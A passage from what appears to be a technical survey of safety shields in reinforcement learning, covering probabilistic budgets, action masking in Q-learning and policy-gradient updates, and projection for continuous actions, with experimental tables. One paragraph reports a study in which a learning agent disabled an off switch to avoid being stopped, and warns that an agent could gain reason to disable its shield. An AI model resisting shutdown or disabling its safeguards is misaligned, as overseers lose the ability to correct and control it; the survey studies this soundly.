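The guarantee again follows by induction. The expected budget never rises and a failure uses a budget of 1, so the probability of failure cannot exceed the starting budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if the shield uses the exact minimum risks, the best policy within the budgets earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit.

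The example shows why such a shield has to act on the policy's whole action distribution. Whether "bold" is allowed in the second stage depends on how often the policy chooses it. The learner must therefore report its probabilities as well as the action it has drawn, which PPO with discrete actions does naturally. If a learner reports only an action, the shield can treat that action as having probability 1. The guarantee still holds, because a random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and the shield keeps each of those within the limit. However, the shield must then always refuse the bold action in the second stage after a bold first stage.

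### Why no shield is least restrictive

For absolute rules, one shield is both safe and least restrictive. Heck and colleagues prove that for probability limits strictly between 0 and 1, such a shield may not exist. For example, suppose the limit is a 50% chance of death, and a fair coin sends an agent into the left or the right room, each with a safe lever and a fatal one.

A policy that pulls the fatal lever in only the left room or only the right room meets the limit, but one that pulls it in both rooms dies every time. What the shield observes in the left room doesn't show what the policy would have done in the right room, so the shield must block some acceptable policies or allow an unacceptable one.

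Heck and colleagues choose to refuse some acceptable policies. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and adds recorded choices one by one, as long as the worst permitted policy still meets the limit. They tried it on a simulated delivery drone whose agent pursued reward alone, with a crash limit of 20%:

| Shield | Crash risk | Share of the agent's choices allowed |
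|---|---|---|
| One that checks each action separately | 24.0% | 100% |
| One that tolerates no avoidable risk | 0.0% | 20.7% |
| One built from recorded choices | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The same method can add choices while the agent is running, but they must wait until the episode ends. Suppose the shield for the two rooms initially allows only the safe levers and updates immediately. In either room, adding the fatal lever would keep the total risk at 50%, so the shield would allow it. The agent would then die whichever way the coin fell, although every shield in the sequence was safe by itself.

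### When the model or the cost estimate is learned

The budget method and the method of Heck and colleagues both need the true transition probabilities, at least for the part of the environment that affects safety, but people often have only data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates an interval for each probability from data and applies the budget method to the worst case within those intervals. For example, if an action has caused no crashes in 100 trials, a 95% confidence interval for its crash probability still runs from 0 to 3.6%.

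The safety guarantee still holds after this change, but in a weaker form. Every policy that the shield permits meets the limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with a chosen confidence (95% in the experiments). *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for shields that use a fixed set of recorded data.

Single best estimates give no such protection. In the experiments of *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, shields that relied on them often broke the limit when data were scarce. The shields with intervals stayed within it, but they reduced reward somewhat, and in one version of Pac-Man they needed more data before they could be built. Data alone cannot prove that a transition never happens, so the method has to assume either that the possible transitions are known or that each has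 at least some minimum probability. The data came from a simulator, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. Collecting them on a real machine would require a separate safeguard.

While the agent trains, Goodall and Belardinelli's method learns a model of how the system moves. The safety guarantee holds only once this model is well calibrated, and it assumes that the system responds smoothly to small changes.

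Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, do without a model of the environment. A second critic learns the lowest future cost achievable after each action, and the shield uses its estimates to adjust the policy's action distribution. If Δ is the critic's largest error and γ the discount factor for costs, then

expected cost ≤ budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

This limits the average discounted cost over many runs, so a single run may exceed the limit. The error term can also be large. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, and the budgets in the experiments were only 5 or 10. *PROSH* did better in the experiments than the bound suggests. It mostly kept within its budget across six simulated robot tasks with three training runs each, and its occasional violations were small. Its proof that the shield preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic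 environments.

The inequality is the same for every learner, but the value of Δ can depend on the learner, because the critic trains on experience that the learner helps to collect. If the learner seldom visits some part of the environment, the critic may be inaccurate there.

The experiments behind these results cover several kinds of learner, though usually one per paper:

| Work | What the guarantee limits | What it needs | Learner in the experiments |
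|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, 2025 | Chance of failure in a run | Known safety-relevant probabilities | PPO |
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Chance of failure in a run, with stated confidence | Intervals that contain the true probabilities | PPO |
| *PROSH* | Expected discounted cost | An accurate cost critic | TD3 |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Chance of failure in a run | Backup controller, safe region, calibrated model | Policy trained on experience simulated by the learned model |
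| Heck and colleagues | Chance of failure in a run | Known probabilities | Fixed agents: reward-seeking, cautious and random |
| Brorholt and colleagues | No limit for a whole run | Known possible transitions | Q-learning |

Brorholt and colleagues write that most other reinforcement-learning algorithms could replace Q-learning in their method. That is true of the procedure, since the shield's calculation uses only counts of observed transitions. But a different learner would visit different states, which would change the counts and therefore the shield. In the aircraft task, their shield rated familiar routes as safer than unexplored ones only because there was more data about them, and it then kept the agent on an imperfect route.

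## Theory: rules on discrete actions in Q-learning and policy-gradient updates

When a shield changes an action, the training record can contain either the action the policy proposed or the one the environment received. A choice that works for Q-learning can cause policy-gradient updates in the wrong direction.

### Four ways to record a step

Suppose the vehicle, at speed 3 with 8 free cells ahead, proposes to accelerate and the shield makes it hold its speed. It covers 3 cells, earns 3 points and now has 5 free cells. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four learning tuples that could describe this step. With a penalty of 1 point for a refused proposal, they are:

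| Learning tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Accelerate | 3 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | Accelerate | 2 |
| Executed action | Hold | 3 |
| Both (two records) | Accelerate, and hold | 2, and 3 |

All four contain the next state the vehicle actually reached. Krasowski and colleagues expect the proposed action to suit on-policy learning, because it came from the current policy, and the executed action to suit off-policy learning. Masking discrete actions removes this choice, but the learning algorithm must still account for the mask when it updates.

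### Masks in Q-learning

A mask can enter Q-learning in three places. When the learner explores, it draws its random action from the safe ones. When it acts greedily, it takes the safe action with the highest estimate. When it updates an estimate, it uses the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where a′ ranges only over the safe actions in s′

The first two changes are enough to keep the agent safe. The third is easy to overlook. Rule-interposing learning omits it, which caused the wrong target in the earlier trap example. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows that omitting it can reduce the return even when every estimate is correct.

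In their example, an agent first chooses between two branches. The upper branch leads to a fork, where one path gives a reward of 3 but passes through an unsafe state and the other gives 1. The lower branch gives 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the upper branch at 3. If a mask restricts only the choice of action, the agent takes the upper branch, where the mask blocks the better path, and receives 1. If the mask also applies to the target, Q-learning values the upper branch at 1, so the agent takes the lower branch and receives 2.

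Kalweit and colleagues also trained DQN agents to change lanes in a traffic simulator, with rules about safety, keeping right and the number of lane changes. All the agents learned from the same 500,000 recorded steps. Agents with a mask only on the choice of action did not change lanes in any of ten training runs. Agents that also had a mask in the target drove close to the desired speed and kept every rule.

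Q-learning also makes it easy to find the best action the shield allows, because every action already has an estimated value, as Brorholt and colleagues point out. Zhang and colleagues could have used this action as the replacement instead of a random one.

A learner that records only executed actions gets no evidence about the refused ones. *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) adds a term to DQN's training loss so that the agent can also learn from refusals. With this term, agents hit the constraints less often during training and approached the best policy sooner than ordinary DQN agents.

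### Why Q-learning can use the executed action

The update for Q(s, a) depends on what happened after action a in state s, not on how likely the policy was to choose it. The record "hold, 3 points" is therefore sound evidence about holding speed, even if the shield made the choice. Kalweit and colleagues trained their method on about 20,000 recorded steps of human driving on German highways. In simulated traffic of 20 to 40 vehicles, the trained agent drove as well as agents trained on simulated data, though the difference was larger in denser traffic.

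Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that tabular Q-learning that updates on executed actions converges to the correct values for the environment without overrides if every action keeps occurring in every state. A permanent shield violates this condition because forbidden actions never occur. Restricting the maximum to safe actions solves the problem because no update target then depends on a forbidden action's estimated value.

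Langlois and Everitt also show that whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy does not fully predict how it responds to overrides. They tested two versions of SARSA, an on-policy algorithm. One version updates towards the value of a next action drawn from the policy, and it converges to the same values as Q-learning. The other uses the next action actually executed, so its learned values account for future overrides.

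The difference appeared in a grid world where a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and the first version of SARSA left the switch alone, while the second version disabled it. A mask in the Q-learning target also makes the learner plan around future restrictions. Kalweit and colleagues wanted this, but it could give the agent a reason to disable the shield if any of its actions made that possible.

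### The masked policy gradient

Some safeguards for value-based learning have no known counterpart in policy-gradient learning. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes one that splits the reward into parts and can give zero weight to the part for an unwanted behaviour, but notes that it is unclear how to extend the method to policy-based algorithms. Action masks do carry over, but the learner has to use the right probabilities.

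A policy network usually produces one number per action, called a logit, and converts the logits l into probabilities with the softmax function:

π(a) = exp(l_a) / Σ exp(l_j)

After each step, REINFORCE changes the logit of every action j in proportion to the return times the score, which is 1 − π(j) if j is the recorded action and −π(j) otherwise. Unlike Q-learning's update, this one contains the policy's probabilities.

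If the recorded actions occur with probabilities μ, the average score for action j is

μ(j) − π(j)

When the learner records actions drawn from its own policy, μ equals π and the average is zero. This is correct because if all actions earn the same return, changing the policy would not increase it.

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain that a mask usually works by replacing the logit of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. This makes the action's probability practically zero.

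If three actions have equal logits, the unmasked policy is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and masking the third action changes it to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the learner uses the masked probabilities in its update, the score is (1/2, −1/2, 0) after the first action and (−1/2, 1/2, 0) after the second. These scores average to zero under the masked policy, and the update never changes the third logit.

Now suppose the learner samples from the masked policy but uses the unmasked probabilities in its update. The score is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) after the first action and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) after the second, so the average is

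(1/6, 1/6, −1/3)

The third logit keeps falling when the return is a constant 1 and keeps rising when it is a constant −1. In the second case, the network assigns more and more probability to the forbidden action, which goes unnoticed until the mask is removed.

Huang and Ontañón prove that the update with masked probabilities is a valid policy gradient. In each state, a mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is also differentiable and the policy gradient theorem applies to it. The average update therefore points in the right direction, but a neural network may still not reach the best policy.

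*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) explains the mismatch as a form of off-policy learning. Such learning needs data that include every action the updated policy might choose, but the mask removes some of them. The paper's solution is again to differentiate the shielded policy, and it extends this approach to uncertain sensors. If there is an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating towards one causes a crash 90% of the time, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the action's probability by 0.28 and then rescales all the probabilities. Risky actions remain possible, so the method also penalises unsafe policies.

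In practice, the mismatch may do less harm than the example suggests. PPO usually subtracts a baseline, the critic's prediction of the average return, so only differences from it affect the policy. With an exact baseline, the masked and unmasked gradients are equal on average. Suppose the two allowed actions return 6 and 4 and the baseline is 5. Both gradients then average (1/2, −1/2, 0). If the critic predicts 3 instead, the masked average stays the same, but the unmasked one gains an extra 2 × (1/6, 1/6, −1/3). The mismatch therefore has the most effect early in training, when the critic is least accurate.

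### Replacement and the policy gradient

Replacement creates a similar problem. Let the policy be (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and let the shield always replace the third action with the second. The environment then receives the first two actions half the time each. If the learner records executed actions, the average score is

(0.5, 0.5, 0) − (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) = (0, 0.3, −0.3)

Even a constant reward of 1 therefore shifts the policy away from the forbidden third action and towards the second. A constant reward of −1, like the penalty for a move in Zhang and colleagues' grid world, shifts the policy towards the forbidden action.

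If the learner records the actions it proposes, those actions come from its own policy, so the average score is zero. The shield then counts as part of the environment, but without a penalty, training does not discourage the learner from proposing the third action.

The usual off-policy correction does not fix the problem with recording executed actions. It multiplies each update by the policy's probability of the action divided by the probability that the action is actually executed, which gives 0.5/0.5 = 1 for the first action and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the second. The average score becomes (0.15, 0.06, −0.21), which is still not zero, because the third action never occurs in the data and no weights on the other two can make up for its absence.

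The update does work if it differentiates the probability that the policy and shield together execute the action. For the second action, that probability is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, because the shield also executes it whenever the policy proposes the third. The average score is then zero again.

The same difficulty arises in training language models. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) describes a method that intervenes while a model generates practice answers. The method then updates the model with GRPO, a policy-gradient method without a critic, using the probabilities from before the intervention. The paper calls this an "approximate on-policy update". An exact correction would have to track every effect of the intervention on the sampling probabilities. Common sampling methods also exclude unlikely words, which leaves the same kind of gap as the missing third action.

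### Moving rule-interposing learning to PPO

Rule-interposing learning stores the executed action, so replacing DQN with PPO in its pseudocode without other changes would cause this drift. Either of two small changes would prevent it. A safety rule that always applies can become a mask, as long as the program stores the mask with each step and uses the masked probabilities in the update. Alternatively, the program can keep replacing actions but store the proposed actions instead of the executed ones.

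An acceleration rule overrides the policy only with probability P_t, which falls over time. Suppose the rules recommend k actions, and let F be the total probability that the policy gives to all the others. Since the replacement is random, the probability of executing action a is

μ(a) = π(a) + P_t · F / k if the rules recommend a

μ(a) = (1 − P_t) · π(a) otherwise

PPO could use this formula directly. Storing proposals would also give the right gradient at each moment, but the environment would seem to change as the rules faded.

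None of these changes helps when a rule recommends a single action and always overrides the alternatives. The step then contributes no gradient, as in the REINFORCE failure described earlier. Storing proposals doesn't help either, because every proposal leads to the same action. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives the same zero gradient for states where a fixed controller takes over. The paper mentions a common remedy, an extra loss that trains the policy to imitate the controller.

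This could matter a lot for Space War and Breakout, where almost every move at first comes from Zhang and colleagues' rules. DQN can use those moves because it learns from what followed them. PPO's policy would learn little until the rules began to fade, although its critic could still learn to predict returns.

### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared ways of handling invalid actions when training agents with PPO in a small real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point each time it harvested resources and 1 point each time it returned them to its base. To act, it first had to select a cell containing one of its units. Usually only two cells qualified, so a random choice was valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% of the time on the largest.

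The mask removed unsuitable cells from the choice of which unit to use and which to attack, though the agent could still choose other invalid details, such as a direction. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps. The table gives average returns from four training runs:

| Method | 4 × 4 map | 10 × 10 map | 16 × 16 map | 24 × 24 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, with masked probabilities in the update | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
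| Mask, with unmasked probabilities in the update | 59.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| No mask, best of four penalties from 0 to −1 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mask during training only | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked on the smallest map but almost completely failed on the others. Penalized agents usually learned to avoid invalid actions but rarely found the valid ones that earned points. A penalty of −1 was especially harmful because it discouraged exploration. Masked agents received their first reward within 0.08% of the training time on every map.

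The mismatched update did surprisingly well, and its agent even learned to cross the smallest map for extra resources. But on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for the correct update. Its policy also changed far more with each update.

The formula for the average score may explain this. On the largest map, the unmasked policy starts with only 0.35% of its probability on the two useful cells, while with the mask, every choice is one of those two. Whenever the baseline is wrong, the gap between μ and π produces a large spurious update.

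When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the agents still earned far more reward on the three larger maps than agents trained with penalties. But on the largest map, they selected an unsuitable cell in about 150 of at most 200 actions per game. Such an action only wastes a turn in this game, though in other settings an unsafe action could cause a crash.

Carr and colleagues found that REINFORCE agents also kept some of the benefit of a shield after it was removed. They trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell gradually to zero. Both groups did better than agents that had never had a shield, and gradual removal preserved almost all of the shielded performance. Gradual removal closely resembles the fading override in rule-interposing learning.

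### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

The theorem about masked gradients explains why masking is correct, but not why training without a mask can go so badly. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) identify one cause in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. For example, an agent might be in a long corridor with a staircase at the end. "Descend" is useless everywhere in the corridor, so each update makes it less probable there. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the action also becomes less probable at the staircase, before the agent has ever been there.

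Their proof assumes that each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, and it needs two further conditions. In the states the agent visits, the invalid action must be worse than the best valid one. The features of the unvisited state must also overlap with those of the visited states, on an average that gives more weight to states with stronger updates. If there are n actions, all equally likely at first, then after T updates

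π_T(a | s*) ≤ exp(−K_T) / n

Here s* is the unvisited state, and K_T is the total downward push that the updates have passed on to action a in that state. With 43 actions, a K_T of 5.5 is enough to reduce the probability of a from 2.3% to below 0.01%.

An entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the policy random, stops the probability from reaching zero. The guaranteed minimum is

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

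where r_max is the largest reward and β is the weight of the bonus. This offers little practical protection. With a largest reward of 1 and the values Huang and Ontañón used, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the minimum is exp(−10,000).

Zabounidis and colleagues observed the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. Without a mask, PPO's probability of descending while on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 50% and 100%.

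The unmasked agents eventually made up much of the difference. For the strongest of three network designs, the final return in Craftax was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. Suppression therefore seems to slow training more than it lowers final performance, at least when training is long enough for the agent to rediscover the action.

The same mechanism could affect a shield that penalises refused proposals. If the vehicle trains mostly near obstacles, penalties for trying to accelerate there could also make it less likely to accelerate on an open track. A mask avoids this because it gives the forbidden action's logit no gradient.

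For the same reason, a masked agent may never learn when an action is valid. In Craftax, the return of mask-trained agents fell to −0.9 without the true masks, a much sharper drop than in Huang and Ontañón's game. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network both to play and to predict which actions were valid. The strongest design scored 43.2 using these predictions in place of the true masks. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is enough for a game but not for a shield that must never let an unsafe action through.

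## Theory and tests: corrected continuous actions in actor-critic learning

When an action can take any value in a range, a shield has no list of actions to mask, so it usually uses projection. Researchers mostly combine projection with actor-critic learning.

### Two places for a projection

Suppose the safe actions are those up to 1 and the actor proposes 1.4. Markgraf and colleagues distinguish two ways to connect the projection.

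The correction can be part of the environment. If the learner proposes 1.4 and the correction changes it to 1, the learner records 1.4 and the outcome, but not the corrected action. Its critic therefore estimates the value of proposed actions, and the learning algorithm needs no changes.

Alternatively, the projection can be the last layer of the policy. The critic then estimates the value of executed actions, and the next action in its update target must be projected too. To improve a deterministic actor, the learner multiplies two slopes:

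effect of the proposal on value = (slope of the critic at the executed action) × (derivative of the projection)

The second slope is how much the executed action changes when the proposed action changes, so this method needs a differentiable shield. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that a non-differentiable shield blocks the signal to the actor, and proposes a shield that takes over smoothly.

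The two arrangements are also easy to mix by mistake. If the critic trains on executed actions but the actor is updated using the critic's values for its raw proposals, the actor relies on estimates for actions the critic never trained on. Rule-interposing learning stores executed actions, so replacing DQN with TD3 in its pseudocode would create this mismatch. Kushwaha and Biron tried such a critic with SAC on cart-pole. One run in ten stalled even with a penalty for corrections, compared with none in ten when the critic trained on proposals. This difference is small, but the mismatched version also made training about six times slower because the shield had to solve a projection for every update target.

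### Why the nearest safe action may not be the best

Imagine a controller that sets the power of two electric heaters, x and y kilowatts, on a shared fuse that allows 2 kW in total. Each room would ideally get 2 kW, but the second room matters four times as much:

Q(x, y) = −(x − 2)² − 4(y − 2)²

A Q-learner with these values picks 2 kW for each heater, which is too much for the fuse. Projection takes 1 kW from each, and the resulting action (1, 1) has a value of −5. The best safe action is (0.4, 1.6), with a value of −3.2. Projection misses it because it selects the safe action closest to the original one, regardless of value.

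Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, describe this problem and recommend that Q-learning instead search for the highest-valued action within the safe set and restrict its update target in the same way. They prove that this gives the best safe policy if the value estimates are correct for every safe action. This restriction is the continuous counterpart of the mask that Kalweit and colleagues used in the Q-learning target.

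### Correcting the policy gradient

An actor can learn to compensate for the projection. If it proposes (1.4, 2.6), the projection subtracts 1 kW from each heater and the environment receives (0.4, 1.6), the best safe action.

Gros and colleagues derive the correction that a deterministic actor needs to learn this. They multiply the critic's slope by M, the projection's derivative matrix. When the safety limits are linear, like the fuse, M removes the part of the slope perpendicular to an active limit and keeps the part that runs along it.

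At (1, 1), the critic's slope is (2, 8), meaning that more power in either room would help. It can be split into two parts:

(2, 8) = (5, 5) + (−3, 3)

The first part raises both heaters equally, which the fuse does not allow. M removes this part and keeps (−3, 3), which moves power from the first room to the second. At the best safe action, the slope is (3.2, 3.2). M removes all of it, so learning correctly stops there.

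Without M, the actor would also follow the (5, 5) part. This would not change the executed action, but it would move the proposal further and further from the safe set. In a neural network, the same parameters determine the actions in other states, so this push could also spoil actions that were already safe. Gros and colleagues show that the gradient without M is biased in general.

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, tested how much the derivative matters on a simulated four-legged robot. They trained SAC with a projection inside the policy, once with the projection's exact derivative and once as if the executed action always moved one-for-one with the proposal. The shield acted in the same way in both versions, so only the learning signal differed. Success rates on three maps that the robot had not seen in training were:

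| Difference from the training maps | Exact derivative | One-for-one approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 98.8% | 89.8% |
| Medium | 88.6% | 41.6% |
| Large | 61.4% | 6.2% |

On the last map, the robot with the exact derivative failed in 38.6% of episodes by colliding, falling or touching the outer wall, even though its shield was on. The shield's safety proof covers a simplified model that moves in continuous time, but the robot has legs, updates its commands only ten times a second, and detects obstacles through a sensor with limited range.

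A policy that draws its actions at random needs a different correction. If it proposes actions from a bell curve, the projection moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe set. A lump of probability builds up there, so the executed action has no ordinary probability density to differentiate. Gros and colleagues prove that the learner can avoid the problem by using the probability of the proposal together with the advantage of the executed action, which is how much better than average that action turns out:

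policy gradient = average of [∇ log π(proposed action) × A(executed action)]

This is the continuous version of recording the proposed action, which also gave the right average for a discrete policy-gradient learner. The paper's contribution is mainly mathematical, since its only numerical example is a small simulated system.

### Action aliasing in one dimension

A correct gradient can still be zero. Suppose the safe actions are again those up to 1, and an action u is worth −(u − 0.5)², so the best action is 0.5. The actor proposes 1.4, and the environment receives 1.

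If the projection is part of the environment, every proposal above 1 receives the same reward of −0.25, as in the earlier example of the vehicle and the smooth ride. An exact critic is therefore flat above 1, so its slope at 1.4 is 0.

If the projection is in the policy, the critic evaluates the executed action, 1. Its slope there is −1, which correctly indicates that a lower action would be better. But moving the proposal slightly from 1.4 does not change the executed action, so the projection's derivative is 0, and

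−1 × 0 = 0

A deterministic actor gets no signal in either arrangement. In the heater example, it lost the signal in only one of two directions and could still shift power between the rooms. When the action is a single number, there is no other direction. With a two-dimensional action, the actor can also lose the signal in both directions at a corner where two limits meet.

A policy with some randomness can escape. If the proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 1.4 and standard deviation 0.5, about 21% of them are below 1. Most of these earn more than −0.25, so the learner learns that lower proposals tend to earn more. The average gradient with respect to the mean is about −0.09, which points in the right direction but is only about a twentieth of the −1.8 it would be without the shield. The gradient also shrinks quickly as the mean rises further above 1. If the mean were 3, only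 about one proposal in 32,000 would be safe.

The shield also changes where such a policy settles. While the standard deviation stays at 0.5, the mean stops at about 0.76 instead of 0.5, because the shield limits how much reward the policy loses by proposing too much but not by proposing too little. The mean approaches 0.5 as the policy becomes less random.

TD3 has a deterministic actor but adds noise to its actions to explore, so some safe actions enter its memory. These help the actor only indirectly, because it follows the critic's slope at its own output. But a neural network trained on both sides of the boundary is rarely perfectly flat beyond it, so an inaccurate critic can give the actor a useful slope by accident when the projection is in the environment. This cannot happen when the projection is in the policy, because the derivative is then zero however inaccurate the critic is.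 Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more harm inside the policy.

The critic does sometimes become flat. In one of the stalled cart-pole runs that Kushwaha and Biron observed, the shield mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The critic's value varied by less than 0.001 over the full action range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned normally.

### When the placement makes no difference

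Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the projection counts as part of the policy or part of the environment, provided that the safe set is convex, so that every proposal has a single nearest safe action. Either way, the state leads to a proposal, the proposal to an executed action, and the executed action to a reward and a next state. Any safe policy is available when the projection is in the environment, because the learner can propose the safe actions itself.

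This theorem concerns the best policy and does not guarantee that a learner will find it. For A2C and similar algorithms, a second result covers the learning process as well. A2C's critic estimates only the value of states. To judge an action, the algorithm uses terms of the form

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

which contain the reward and two states but no action. The rewards and states are the same in both arrangements, and the formula from Gros and colleagues uses the probability of the proposal in both. Two learners that start with the same parameters and have the same experience therefore make identical updates throughout training.

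TD3 is different because its critic takes an action as input. The critic receives the proposed action in one arrangement and the executed action in the other, so the two learners can arrive at different policies.

The theory does not cover PPO or SAC, which add steps to the basic policy gradient. The argument for A2C probably extends to PPO, whose usual form also combines a state-value critic with the probabilities of proposed actions. *FAITH* (2026) uses PPO with these probabilities and the returns from shielded runs.

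SAC is harder to fit in. Its critic takes an action as input, and SAC adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The usual definition of this bonus doesn't apply to executed actions, because their distribution has a lump of probability at the boundary. Cinun and Hu calculate the bonus from the proposals instead. This is practical, but the learner receives a bonus for randomness that the shield may remove before the action is executed.

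### Three remedies for aliasing

All three remedies that Markgraf and colleagues compare use the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, multiplied by a weight w. For a proposal of 1.4 and w = 1, the result is 0.4² = 0.16.

When the projection is in the environment, a reward penalty subtracts this amount from the reward. The critic is then no longer flat beyond 1. Its slope at 1.4 is −0.8, which pushes the actor towards the safe set. Since the penalty is part of the reward, the critic's estimates also include the penalties for later corrections. A policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs the penalty, so the best possible return is not reduced. But a policy with random variation incurs it when acting close to the boundary, and a heavy penalty can drive the policy away from good actions there.

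The same penalty does not help when the projection is inside the policy, because the critic's slope is still multiplied by a derivative of zero. A per-sample loss avoids this by adding the squared distance directly to the actor's loss. It pulls a proposal of 1.4 towards 1, but it accounts for only the current step, and its pull disappears at the boundary. With small update steps, the proposal approaches 1 without crossing it, so it never reaches 0.5.

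The paper introduces the third remedy, a penalty critic. This second critic takes the proposal as input and predicts total future penalties. The actor is trained to keep this prediction low while increasing the value of the executed action. In the paper's one-state illustration, this moved the action into the interior of the safe set, whereas the per-sample loss had left it at the boundary.

A perfect critic would not necessarily achieve this. In the one-dimensional example, the slope of a squared penalty also falls to zero at 1. A neural network tends to round off the corner there, leaving a slope that can move the proposal past 1, and predicted penalties at later steps can push it further. This can help both the reward penalty and the penalty critic.

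*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) aims to produce a policy that works without a shield, which makes aliasing a particular problem. In the example, a critic trained behind the shield values a proposal of 1.4 at −0.25, but without the shield the same action would earn −0.81. The method therefore trains the actor to imitate executed actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. This way, the actor never has to rely on the critic's value estimate for an unsafe proposal.

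### Tests with TD3 and A2C

Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a small robot around obstacles, and running a home's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times and tried four weights for each remedy, from 0.1 to 2.

The table gives TD3's average returns, with the best of the four weights for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

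| Task | In environment | In environment, reward penalty | In policy | In policy, per-sample loss | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Home energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the projection in the policy did much worse on every task except the pendulum, largely because several training runs never converged. This fits the prediction that aliasing is more harmful when the projection is in the policy. Both remedies restored most of the lost performance. In statistical tests, at least one remedy always did as well as or better than the reward penalty in the environment.

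Choosing the best of four weights after seeing the results makes all the remedies look somewhat better than they would in practice. The results also varied widely. On the obstacle task, the standard deviations were around 20 points, as large as many of the differences between methods.

The best remedy seems to depend on how close the best action is to the boundary of the safe set. The penalty critic did better at balancing a pendulum or quadrotor, where the best action is usually well inside the set. The per-sample loss was enough for navigating around an obstacle, where the shortest path runs close to the boundary.

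The reward penalty had mixed effects on TD3. In the home-energy task, even the smallest weight reduced the shield's interventions from about 17 to 3 per episode, but the return got slightly worse. On the pendulum, where the shield rarely intervened, a weight of 2 reduced the return from −11.5 to −45.5. A penalty that makes a learner less dependent on its shield may therefore also lower its return.

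For A2C without a remedy, the two arrangements gave identical results, as the theory predicts. Both did poorly on the pendulum, with an average return of −177 and 170 shield interventions per episode. A2C's random proposals should have given it some signal, but the one-dimensional example suggests that such a signal can be weak. A reward penalty with weight 0.5 improved the return to −25, while a weight of 2 improved it only to −156. The per-sample loss, applied to the mean of the proposals, improved the return to about −7 or −8 with every weight.

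On the obstacle task, A2C had the best return of all, −19.5, without any remedy, and every remedy lowered it. The reward penalty was meant to reduce shield interventions, but with a weight of 1 or 2, they rose from 57 to 100 per episode.

The paper's A2C results for the per-sample loss on the home-energy task are unreliable. They match the TD3 results to the last digit, almost certainly because of a copying mistake.

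Putting the projection in the policy also takes far more computing time than putting it in the environment. Training TD3 took 3.6 times as long on the obstacle task, 6 times as long on the pendulum, and about 12 times as long on the quadrotor and home-energy tasks. General-purpose software that solves each projection and then differentiates the solution took up much of this time.

A shield with an explicit formula could be much faster than one that uses a solver. Cinun and Hu combine thousands of safety conditions into one, so a short formula gives the projection. Their shield took 2.5 milliseconds per action, compared with 30.5 when a solver handled the conditions separately. With 100 actions at once, it still took 2.5 milliseconds, while the solver took 2.5 seconds.

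Penalties for corrections also had mixed effects in their experiments. When they removed a reward term that discouraged corrections but kept the exact derivative, success rose from 61.4% to 76.2% on the most unfamiliar map but fell from 98.8% to 95.6% on the most familiar one. By contrast, Kushwaha and Biron needed a penalty to get their stalled cart-pole runs to recover. A weight of 0.3 was enough, but one run recovered only partly with a weight of 1.

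*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a term to PPO that is much like the per-sample loss. The term draws proposed actions towards those the shield executes, and is meant to make corrections smaller and less frequent.

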